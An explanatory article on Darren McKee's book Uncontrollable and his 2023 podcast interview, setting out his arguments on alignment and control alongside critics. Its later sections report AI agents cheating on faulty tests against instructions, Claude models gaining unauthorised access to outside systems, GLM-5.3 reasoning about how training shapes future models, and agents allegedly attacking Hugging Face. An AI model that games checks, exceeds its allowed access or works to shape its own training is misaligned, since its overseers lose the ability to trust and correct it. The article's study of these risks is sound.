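# Darren McKee on his book Uncontrollable: the Future of Life Institute Podcast interview of December 2023

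## The interview, the author and the book

In a Future of Life Institute Podcast episode released on 1 December 2023, host Gus Docker interviewed the Canadian policy adviser Darren McKee about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people across intellectual tasks. McKee had just published *Uncontrollable: The Threat of Artificial Superintelligence and the Race to Save the World*, which introduces the subject to readers with no background in it. He argues that AI is improving quickly, that people may be unable to align or control the most advanced systems, and that the uncertainty is a reason to prepare now.

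The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the podcast, is a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic and existential risks from AI, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change. It makes grants, runs educational outreach, and advocates at the United Nations, in the US government and in European Union institutions. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who co-founded the institute, wrote the endorsement on the front cover of McKee's book. McKee told Writers N Authors, a website of author interviews, that the institute's podcast was one of the sources he found useful in his research.

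The recording lasts one hour, 40 minutes and 37 seconds. The episode's web page, Future of Life Institute's *Darren McKee on Uncontrollable Superintelligence* (2023), lists a starting time for each of nine segments, which shows roughly how long each one lasts.

| Segment | Starts at | Rough length |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontrollable superintelligence | 0:00:00 | 17 minutes |
| AI goals and the "virus analogy" | 0:16:41 | 12 minutes |
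| Speed of AI cognition | 0:28:36 | 11 minutes |
| Narrow AI and autonomy | 0:39:25 | 13 minutes |
| Reliability of current and future AI | 0:52:23 | 10 minutes |
| Planning for multiple AI scenarios | 1:02:33 | 16 minutes |
| Will AIs seek self-preservation? | 1:18:57 | 9 minutes |
| Is there a unified solution to AI alignment? | 1:27:57 | 2½ minutes |
| Concrete AI safety proposals | 1:30:26 | 10 minutes |

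Going by the segment titles, Docker and McKee spent about 70 of the 100 minutes on what advanced AI might be like and why it might be hard to control, and the last ten on concrete proposals. ("Narrow AI", in the fourth title, means a system built for one kind of task, such as playing chess.) The institute's one-sentence description of the episode mentions only three subjects. One of them is the possibility of a unified solution to alignment, yet the segment on it is by far the shortest. Timestamps are a rough guide, and policy may well have come up earlier.

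The episode page has no transcript, so this account relies on the show notes, descriptions of the book by McKee and its readers, and McKee's other interviews. The most useful of those interviews is Clearer Thinking's *We can't mitigate AI risks we've never imagined* (2023), a conversation with the podcaster Spencer Greenberg that came out six days after Docker's and has a full transcript.

### Darren McKee

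McKee is a policy analyst. According to SGEM (2026), an emergency medicine podcast he appeared on in January 2026, he had more than 17 years of experience as a senior policy adviser and analyst. The biography he gave Writers N Authors lists science and technology, behavioural science and foresight among his fields. Foresight is the practice of working through several plausible futures to test one's assumptions, without picking the most likely one. McKee told Greenberg that he had worked for a while as a foresight analyst. He has master's degrees in experimental psychology and in public administration, the latter with a concentration in global governance.

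He also hosts *The Reality Check*, a podcast on science and critical thinking. According to Clearer Thinking, it had more than 4.5 million downloads by December 2023. He says he has presented hundreds of topics on it. He sits on the board of advisers of the network AI Governance and Safety Canada (AIGS Canada).

Writers N Authors introduces McKee as an AI expert with years of work in the field. His own biography is more modest. It says he had "followed" AI and related issues for years before he joined AIGS Canada, and that in 2021 he co-wrote a chapter on AI and autonomy for a book called *Westworld Psychology*. Nothing in it suggests that he has built AI systems. When he discusses technical questions, he is mostly reporting and interpreting the work of others, so a reader should judge those passages by the research behind them. Planning under uncertainty and how slowly institutions respond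 to a new problem are subjects closer to his own profession.

### Why he wrote the book

McKee (2023) wrote in *Announcing New Beginner-friendly Book on AI Safety and Risk*, a forum post of 25 November, that there were plenty of useful posts, podcasts and articles on AI safety, but no up-to-date book that was solely about the subject and assumed no prior exposure to it, or even to science. He warned people who already followed the debate that they would find little new in his book. He intended it for their friends and relatives, some policymakers, and anyone else just starting to learn.

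McKee told Writers N Authors that no book for a general audience had dealt entirely with the risks of advanced AI. This broader claim is harder to accept. In the same interview he names two books that helped him, Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and *Human Compatible* by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell wrote his book for general readers, and it is about the problem of controlling AI. The narrower claim in the forum post is easier to accept, mainly because it includes the words "up-to-date" and Russell's book dates from 2019, three years before the release of ChatGPT.

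McKee told Writers N Authors that he found a further motive while writing the book. He saw a gap between how fast AI was improving and how well the public understood its progress. He also objected to a small number of people making decisions that might permanently change everyone else's lives, and he wanted readers to know enough to take part.

### How the book is organised

*Uncontrollable* has an introduction and three parts, which SGEM lists as "What is Happening?", "What are the Problems?" and "What Can We Do?". In the introduction, McKee recalls how confidently experts once dismissed nuclear power and how soon they turned out to be wrong.

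The first part moves from present-day AI to the more powerful systems that may follow. McKee told Greenberg that its opening chapter is about intelligence and how much of the modern world human intelligence has built, and says little about AI. He wants readers to appreciate this before he asks them to imagine a machine more intelligent than humans. Later chapters explain how language models and image generators work, and why even their developers do not fully understand what happens inside them. McKee said the explanation of image generators is the most technical passage in the book.

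The second part is the core of the argument, and SGEM counts six problems in it:

1. AI capabilities are growing exponentially.
2. Nobody knows when the most powerful systems will arrive, and the experts disagree.
3. It is hard to make an AI do what people want (the alignment problem).
4. Simple rules, such as the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, do not solve this.
5. People lose control of a technology by degrees as they build their lives around it.
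6. Together these add up to a risk for society as a whole.

Judging by what McKee told Greenberg, at least five of the six have their own chapter. Some of the divisions are practical. The chapter on Asimov's laws introduces alignment gently, and McKee split alignment from control largely because a single chapter on both would have been too long. The separation of timelines from risk has a more substantive reason. One person might expect very capable AI within five years but doubt that it will do harm, while another might fear such a system but expect it only in the distant future. If an author asks them only whether AI will cause a catastrophe soon, their answers may sound alike and hide what they disagree about.

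The third part has two chapters, one on what institutions can do and one on what individuals can do. In the first, McKee proposes policies including public funding for safety research, audits of powerful models, and liability for the harm they cause.

McKee also left a good deal out. He wrote almost nothing about robots, because he thinks AI can be dangerous without a body. He gave consciousness about a paragraph, because he thinks an AI, like a virus, could do great harm without being conscious. (This comparison may be the "virus analogy" in the title of the second segment of Docker's interview.) He spent a couple of paragraphs on whether AI systems "really" have goals, and concluded that it is enough if they act as though they do. Greenberg raised a stronger candidate for inclusion, the risk that the owners of an AI that works exactly as they intend might use it to take an unreasonable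 amount of power. McKee said that he worries about this too, and that the book mentions it but doesn't give it its own chapter.

### AGI, superintelligence, alignment and control

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a person. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that is more capable than people across intellectual tasks. Neither term has an agreed test, and authors set different thresholds.

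McKee sets a rather low threshold for superintelligence. The blogger Peter McCluskey's review of the book, Bayesian Investor's *Uncontrollable* (2025), quotes two of its definitions, "more intelligent than most of us" and a system that "can complete any intellectual task at an expert human level or above". McCluskey calls both weaker than normal, but adds that McKee is clear enough that he means something that might be powerful enough to destroy the world.

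The two definitions also set quite different thresholds. A machine slightly cleverer than the median person would meet the first, but would be hard to distinguish from AGI. The second is much more demanding. No human is an expert in everything, so a system that met it would surpass every individual in breadth even if it never beat the best specialist in any one field. Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access*, quotes "smarter than humans across the board", a phrase from Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, as the established meaning of superintelligence. Bello wrote in October 2026 that existing systems had yet to reach that level, but by McKee's first definition one could argue that some already had. Any forecast of when superintelligence will arrive, including McKee's, therefore depends heavily on the definition used.

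American officials have since made the word "superintelligence" even more confusing. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". As Bello points out, the order's definition covers exactly the same technologies as the older term, so a spam filter may now count as super intelligence in official American usage. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a proper definition for Congress. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December. McKee's use of the word in 2023 predates the order and refers to a possible future system well beyond the AI of that year.

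The other two terms are alignment and control. Some writers treat control as part of alignment, but McKee keeps them apart. He told Greenberg that alignment is about whether an AI does what we want, in the way that we want, and control is about whether we can stop it if it doesn't.

The second half of the alignment question is easy to overlook. An assistant told to clear someone's inbox could delete every message, doing what its owner asked in a way the owner would hate. The word "we" is also a difficulty because people want different things, as in McKee's example of four friends trying to agree on a pizza. He told Greenberg that he sees several alignment problems, and that engineers could solve the technical one, getting an AI to follow anybody's wishes reliably, without settling whose wishes it should follow.

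Alignment and control can each make up for a lack of the other. There would be little need to stop an AI that reliably did what people wanted, and a misaligned system might do only some damage if people could always switch it off. The danger McKee describes requires both to fail and progress to be fast, since slower progress would leave more time to fix either one. He takes some comfort from this, because a real solution to any one of the main problems would ease the rest. The book's title refers only to the failure of control. McKee told Greenberg that he could have added a question mark but chose the blunter form to draw attention to how severe the problem is. The subtitle uses the word "threat", which is a weaker claim than a prediction.

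### The setting in late 2023

The book and the interview appeared when governments had just begun to address the risks of AI. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. On 30 October President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power, and to share their safety test results. Two days later the British government opened the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced systems. The Future of Life Institute's podcast covered the summit in an episode with Mark Brakel, the institute's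 director of policy.

McKee told Greenberg that the order and the summit were signs that countries and companies were starting to act, and he found the recent statements from Washington and Beijing encouraging. He hoped for what he called a mixed success, like that of the treaties that have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without ending it.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after it was issued. The revocation ended the duty to report large training runs, which Bello cites as an example of governments changing limits they had set.

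## Why McKee thinks advanced AI could escape control

McKee argues that the danger from advanced AI requires three things, which he called "planks" in his Clearer Thinking interview: progress too fast for people to correct their mistakes, a failure of alignment, and a failure of control.

In an argument of this form, disaster requires all three failures to happen. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 50% chance and that they are independent. The chance of all three is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so someone could think each failure as likely as not and still see a seven in eight chance of avoiding disaster. Halving the chance of any one failure would also halve the chance of disaster.

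But the failures are probably not independent. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to turn out hard or easy to manage, and that each failure has an 80% chance of happening if it is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. Each failure still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of all three is 51.2% in the hard case and 0.8% in the easy one. The average is 26%, about double the earlier figure. If the three failures always happened together, the chance of all three would be 50%.

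There are good reasons to expect such links. Fast progress leaves less time for alignment research, a more capable system is harder to stop, and competition between companies worsens both problems. Links can also lower the risk. If an AI misbehaves early and visibly, people may tighten their control over it, making another failure less likely. McKee and his critics disagree largely about which kind of link will be stronger.

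The conjunction covers only the loss of control. McKee told Writers N Authors that AI could do harm by accident, through misuse, or by seeking power. Misuse doesn't require alignment to fail in the technical sense, because an AI that obeys a terrorist is still under someone's control.

### Alignment: loopholes and bad rules

Developers cannot check what an AI will aim for by reading its code. McKee told Writers N Authors that people write the learning algorithm but the system does most of the learning on its own, and that nobody can say precisely why ChatGPT gives a particular answer. Developers mostly have to judge alignment from behaviour, and a good test score may not show that a system is aligned.

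One reason is reward hacking, in which a system meets the literal terms of a goal but defeats its purpose. McKee's example is Playfun, a program that was supposed to play Tetris without losing. A Tetris player loses when the falling blocks pile up to the top of the screen, and Playfun avoided this by pausing the game indefinitely. McKee told Greenberg that people new to the subject don't expect this, because they assume a machine would not do anything so stupid and don't picture machines as lawyers hunting for loopholes. Playfun was harmless and needed no great intelligence to do this, but McKee worries that a system with far more ways to act could also meet its goal while defeating the purpose.

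McKee uses Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics to argue that simple rules won't keep advanced AI under control. The First Law forbids a robot to harm a human or to let a human come to harm through inaction. The Second Law requires it to obey orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. McKee calls the laws "not even remotely viable". He asks, for example, whether a robot surgeon could cut into a patient to remove a tumour, since the cut is an injury.

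In his review for Bayesian Investor, McCluskey considers this worry out of date. Around 2020, he feared that developers would need to program something like the Three Laws into an AI before it was clever enough to understand them. In his view, by January 2025 models understood the laws better than 90% of people do, while developers could still at least partly change the models' goals. He thinks such a model has enough common sense to answer the surgery question wisely.

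He is probably right about surgery, but an AI can understand a rule without following it. McCluskey himself still wonders how thoroughly developers can make a system trained to predict text obey the laws when other pressures on its goals conflict with them. He sees a deeper problem if an AI follows the First Law perfectly. It would have to prevent every harm it could, so it would shift most of the world's resources from things like beer and skiing to curing cancer and depression. It would obey orders under the Second Law only after that work was done. He talked Anthropic's Claude into agreeing that the work might take well over 90% of rich countries' GDP, though he wondered whether it was just telling him what he wanted to hear. McCluskey would rather rank obeying orders above avoiding harm, but a robot that did this would also carry out harmful orders.

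McKee compares AI to a virus to answer a different doubt, whether an AI without consciousness or "real" goals could be dangerous. Saying that Playfun's goal was to avoid losing is useful because it predicts what the program did, whatever was or wasn't going on inside it. The virus comparison answers the objection, but it isn't evidence that AI is dangerous, since most mindless things are harmless. It is also a poor guide to how an AI might resist people, because viruses get past vaccines through mutation and selection, whereas an AI might work out what its operators will do next.

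McCluskey also complains that McKee never quite explains how misalignment leads to extinction. Going by the book alone, he would expect a large risk of a safe but mediocre existence, like that of the pampered humans in the film *WALL-E*. He mostly forgives the omission, because the subject is tricky and few upcoming decisions depend on which outcome is more likely. Other writers often explain the link with a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Power and raw materials would help it make more of them, so it takes all it can get, including what people need to survive. This gives the AI a motive but assumes that it can get that much power and that nobody can stop it, so the argument is only as strong as the case that control will fail.

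### Control: how people might give it up

McKee expects people to give up control of AI gradually and, at first, willingly. In the Clearer Thinking interview, he said this might happen because people want what AI offers, and companies and governments have strong incentives to build it into office software, personal assistants, weapons and surveillance. Society would then reorganise around the technology, and by the time anyone wanted to back out, doing so would be extremely difficult.

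McKee uses the phone as a small example of having less control than it seems. You choose your phone and when to use it, but you would give up a great deal by living without one, and you can't really have one without accepting the user agreements or connecting to the internet. The example works better for individuals than for whole societies, because a government can change the terms on which companies sell phones even if no customer can.

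McKee's example on the larger scale is the internet. Hospitals, city services and world trade all depend on it, and it has no kill switch. A kill switch would require countries and businesses to agree on when to use it and then act quickly, which McKee finds very implausible. It would also be an ideal target for terrorists, which is a reason not to build one. Shutting down the internet would be technically difficult too, because when one part fails, others keep working. McKee thinks an advanced AI could likewise run on many servers in many countries, and some of those countries would be less willing to act than others.

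McKee is right that nobody can switch off the whole internet, but governments have switched off their own part of it, as Egypt's did for several days in early 2011. AI systems vary even more in how easily they can be shut off. A company that runs a model only in its own data centres can withdraw it, although doing so would hurt the company and its customers. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall it.

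Greenberg objected that the internet doesn't resist being shut down, whereas an AI agent's goals might give it an incentive to subvert the people trying to stop it. McKee agreed, calling such analogies "mental stepping stones", and said that this difference should make people more concerned about AI. But the objection also means that the internet is evidence only for the social obstacles to a shutdown, and that the claim that an AI would resist needs separate evidence.

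The speed of AI could make it harder to control. McKee told Greenberg that AI differs from earlier dangers in its speed, insight and capability, and that people are not prepared for how fast such systems could change the world. He used "insight" to mean that an AI might discover things about the world that people don't know and so would find hard to guard against. McCluskey applies the point about speed to war, where a military that keeps humans in the loop may react too slowly to compete with a more automated one. He judges McKee's case on control not quite conclusive, but more than enough to create a "presumption of danger".

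### "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject that presumption. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform society, but over decades.

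Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which is its ability to change its environment. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they dispute that capable systems must therefore gain dangerous amounts of power. People who fear superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone could prevent this, so they put their hopes in alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead limit the power. They suggest audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold, reversible actions, and giving each system only the access its task requires. None of these measures requires a person to approve every decision, which they agree would waste much of the benefit of automation.

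Speed worries them less than it worries McKee. They say few real tasks need superhuman speed. For those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, they say engineers build a narrow automated tool for the fast part while people keep control of the whole. They also expect AI adoption to be slow. Electric generators took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures because factory owners first had to redesign their factories.

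Narayanan and Kapoor think the system in the paperclip story would fail long before anyone gave it real responsibility. A robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might steal them or ignore traffic laws, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. This kind of link in the conjunction lowers the risk, because visible misalignment leads to tighter control. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which seemed in early 2025 to have about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements settled the question.

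The argument is weaker against a system that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They regard deception as an engineering problem that is easier to solve because developers can examine a model's internals. They also leave out military AI, where McCluskey finds the scariest reason to give up control. They concede that market forces and regulators have so far failed to make social media safe, partly because it is hard to prove what caused a given harm. McKee told Greenberg that social media and the phone were examples of how people lose control of a technology.

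### Autonomy, reliability and self-preservation since 2023

The Future of Life Institute's show notes list segments on autonomy, reliability and self-preservation. When McKee discussed similar topics with Writers N Authors, he could cite poker-playing programs and manipulative behaviour in simulated settings. Researchers in 2026 had much more evidence to draw on.

Much of the newer evidence concerns agents, AI systems that plan and use tools with little human direction. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on a total of 20,111 agents, fixing each design and his predictions in advance. He gave the agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. He told them not to write code to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. He counted an agent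 as cheating if it made the faulty test pass. In most experiments, agents could also see their teammates' work. The results below come from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Team record shows only honest work | 4% |
| Team record shows a cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| Record shows a cheat after review by another AI, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |
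| Network of 256 agents, no neighbour cheating | 2% |
| Network of 256 agents, at least one neighbour cheating | 44% |

These results bear on the Three Laws dispute, because every agent had a plain rule against cheating and many broke it. They are also evidence against assuming that agents fail independently. A company that tested this model alone would see it cheat 7% of the time, and might reasonably add more agents as a safeguard. If the agents copied one another, the safeguard would be much weaker than it looked. Narayanan and Kapoor's early tests would catch the problem only if they resembled the conditions in which the system was later used.

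The same experiments also produced reassuring results. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In the 256-agent networks, warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them, and none of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem. But once a team record had marked a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning. Vaid planted the first cheat himself in most experiments and tested only programming problems with one faulty test, so his percentages don't measure how often AI agents cheat at work.

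AI models have also behaved unreliably outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests run without the models' usual cyber safeguards. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the tests were misconfigured and the models had a real connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames both poor operational security and the models, for motivated reasoning and for doing harm to complete a narrow task. Misconfiguration can't be the whole explanation, because in a separate case the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model took unauthorised actions online.

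Narayanan and Kapoor see testing as the stage at which organisations find problems before they matter, but here the tests themselves caused the damage. However, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. No human team could read that many, so Anthropic had to rely on its own model to check its models' behaviour. Its earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four cases, which dated from January 2026 and came to light only in August.

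In theory, almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid being switched off or retrained to want something else, because either would make it less likely to achieve that goal. This is true even if the AI has no fear of death. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), written for the safety lab Apollo Research, reports evidence about retraining. Højmark and Newman were reading transcripts of ordinary tests of GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, when they noticed that it occasionally reasoned about how its actions might shape future models through training. Nobody had prompted it to, and the tests didn't mention training.

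This matters because a misaligned model could behave well during training to keep its goals from changing, then pursue them afterwards. That would be very hard to do effectively without this kind of reasoning. In the cases Højmark and Newman describe, however, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it took to be its developers'. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about tests and rewards during training. They found no attempt to avoid being switched off, so the cases are evidence of an ability that a model might use to preserve itself, but only weak evidence that GLM-5.3 wants to survive.

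Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August estimates how much risk all this adds up to in the company's own models, and its structure is much like that of McKee's planks. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that if it had, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security professionals, the company rated the overall risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

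Outside checks on that argument have been limited. Three researchers at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed it in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes their work as relatively lightweight, and they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the researchers kept their conclusions unchanged. They expect different terms for future reviews.

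METR had more evidence when it turned to the part of the argument about fast progress. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed in November, drew on extensive private data from Anthropic. METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. If AI does speed up its own development, people will have less time to fix alignment and control.

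## What McKee proposes, and how he reasons under uncertainty

McKee treats when ASI might arrive and how dangerous it would be as separate questions. Greenberg does the same in conversation, and starts with the danger. He said in the Clearer Thinking interview that he first asks people to imagine an AI that does some job as well as 99% of the people who do it now. After they have talked through what would follow, he asks whether such an AI is 10 years away or 1,000.

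### McKee's dates and risk figures

McKee's dates for ASI are loose. According to McCluskey's review in Bayesian Investor, the book first predicts ASI in 10 years and later says it might take 10 or 30. Counting from 2023, that means some time between 2033 and 2053. McCluskey finds the vagueness fairly appropriate because the experts are uncertain too.

A review in The Charlatan, a student newspaper at Carleton University in Ottawa, quotes the book as giving a "10 percent chance" of human extinction from advanced AI. The reviewer links the figure to risk assessments by AI experts, so it is safer to read it as McKee's report of expert opinion than as his own calculation. The figure may also assume that ASI arrives. If so, and if ASI has a 50% chance of arriving by some date, the risk from ASI built by that date is about 5%.

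McKee gave more personal estimates in *What is your p(doom)?*, a London Futurists podcast episode about the book. He named the date by which he thinks ASI is 50% likely to exist and his "p(doom)", the probability that it proves catastrophic. The show notes mention both estimates but don't include the numbers.

McKee told Greenberg that everyone is more or less guessing about advanced AI, though some guesses are better than others. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, but nobody has built AGI. McKee therefore combines several weak signals: surveys of experts, the views of leading researchers, and the forecasting site Metaculus, where forecasts in late 2023 pointed to AGI in 2030 or earlier.

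By late 2026 the early end of his range looked more plausible than it had in 2023. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. But well-specified tasks are only part of what people do, and McKee's stricter definition of ASI requires expert performance on every intellectual task.

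Opinion inside the industry had also shifted. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, as saying that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In January 2025, McCluskey had already noticed growing confidence among AI companies. He wondered whether they knew more than other experts or whether optimists were more likely to run AI companies.

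### Foresight and forecasting

McKee values forecasting, which gives a probability to a specific event by a specific date, but he would use foresight alongside it. In one foresight exercise, you imagine that AGI arrived in 10 years, then in 20, then in 30. Each time, you ask what must have happened along the way and what people should have done years earlier to prepare. In another, you follow the consequences of one change. For example, if image generators catch on, more people make pictures. That may leave less work for professional artists, which has further effects.

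McKee's reason for doing this is that forecasters can miss enormous events. *The Economist*'s preview of 2020, published in late 2019, did not mention a pandemic. During the pandemic, Washington State allowed free marijuana for people who got vaccinated, and McKee asks readers to imagine how ridiculous that prediction would have sounded in 2006.

But if almost anything is plausible, planners have too many futures to prepare for, and Greenberg asked how they could choose among them. McKee admitted that he had no fixed method beyond looking at history and trends. He also admitted that foresight doesn't lead to obvious policy recommendations, though it can still help planners compare policies. Training independent inspectors would be useful whether AGI took 5 years or 25, while an emergency halt to AI development would make sense mainly if the danger were close.

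### Is doing nothing neutral?

McKee argues that nobody can stay neutral on AI policy. Some people see no problem and want no action, while others want action immediately. In his view, anyone who says "I don't know" and does nothing has in practice sided with the first group. He told Greenberg that he wasn't fully confident in this argument.

He is right that inaction has consequences, but we can't tell from this which action would have better ones. The argument also applies to every other problem. Greenberg pointed out that people have limited attention, so for most issues it is sensible to accept the default.

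Greenberg also observed that each side cites uncertainty to support its own conclusion. One side says that people who demand drastic measures are overconfident because nobody knows what will happen, and the other says that the same uncertainty makes it reckless not to take precautions. McKee replied by asking how long preparation takes. If the world needs 10 or 20 years to organise itself against a problem, it has to start now even if the problem is 20 years away.

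This is a better argument than the one about neutrality, because it doesn't depend on ASI being close. But McKee overstated his evidence for it. He said the world was in no better position to deal with the next pandemic, and when Greenberg asked whether he really believed that, he changed his answer to "mixed". The argument also supports slow work, such as research and training inspectors, better than it supports detailed early rules, which may regulate the wrong thing.

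An invented example shows where the two kinds of uncertainty enter the calculation. Suppose a policy costs $50 billion and guards against a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year. If the risk is 10% and the policy removes a hundredth of it, the risk falls to 9.9%. The expected benefit is 0.1% of $100 trillion, or $100 billion, twice the cost. The second row of the table covers the possibility that the policy backfires, for example by driving AI development to a country with weaker laws.

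| Effect of the $50 billion policy | Expected benefit if the risk is 10% | Expected benefit if the risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to remove a hundredth of the risk | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| 60% likely to remove a hundredth, 40% likely to add a hundredth | $20 billion | $2 billion |

Only the top left case justifies the cost. Someone who values the loss from extinction at far more than $100 trillion will act on much smaller risks, but only through policies that are more likely to help than to harm. If a policy is equally likely to do either, its expected benefit is zero, however much is at stake. McKee's case for precaution deals mostly with uncertainty about the size of the risk, and less with whether a given policy would work.

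### The proposals and what became of them

McKee proposes public funding for safety research that companies have little commercial reason to do. He told Writers N Authors that people developing AI outnumber safety researchers by 100 to 1. He told Greenberg that learning how AI systems reach their decisions would help with present problems, such as biased algorithms, as well as future ones. Britain has funded a government institute for AI safety since 2023, but on a much smaller scale than the "moonshot" McKee calls for in the book.

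**Audits, evaluations and licensing.** Auditors check whether a company's safety controls work, and evaluators test what its models can do. Under licensing, a company would also need a regulator's permission to go ahead. The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them since August 2025. In the United States, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

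1. internal controls that monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
2. an internal team that checks those controls
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described it as formal self-regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

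Senators were discussing something closer to licensing. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft bill would impose a duty of care on AI companies, give the government power to block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Ya Libnan reported that, under the duty of care, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A power to block is weaker than a licence if a company may proceed until the government objects.

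**Liability.** A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent that harm, and no regulator has to tell it how. Liability works less well for a catastrophe that would cost more than any company could pay. McCluskey calls liability one of the safer proposals, but warns that if it slowed American companies significantly, the most powerful AI might come from countries with weaker legal systems.

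California is testing how far existing law goes. On 16 November 2026 it sued OpenAI over a July cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents carried out the attack over two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI was using a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous.

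The state wants $2,500 from each of the two defendants for each proven violation. Even 100,000 violations by each would come to $500 million, which is small compared with the roughly $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was reportedly seeking. The state also wants court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices, which might matter more. A law written for AI was still being drafted. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported in October that a House Democrat had circulated a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

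**Transparency and security.** McKee wants companies to disclose more about their systems and safety procedures. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Some companies volunteer more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators about as much internal access as its own risk assessors have.

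A company that volunteers information can also choose what to leave out. California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. METR had unusual access for its assessment of Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. METR was free to tell readers about the redactions.

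McKee uses "security" to mean protecting AI companies against both hackers and physical intruders. A thief who copies a powerful model can ignore every rule its developer follows.

**Labelling.** McCluskey thinks mandatory labels on AI-generated content are the book's least impressive idea. They would expose many amateur fakes, but he expects a professional disinformation agency or a misaligned ASI to ignore the law. China has required such labels since September 2025.

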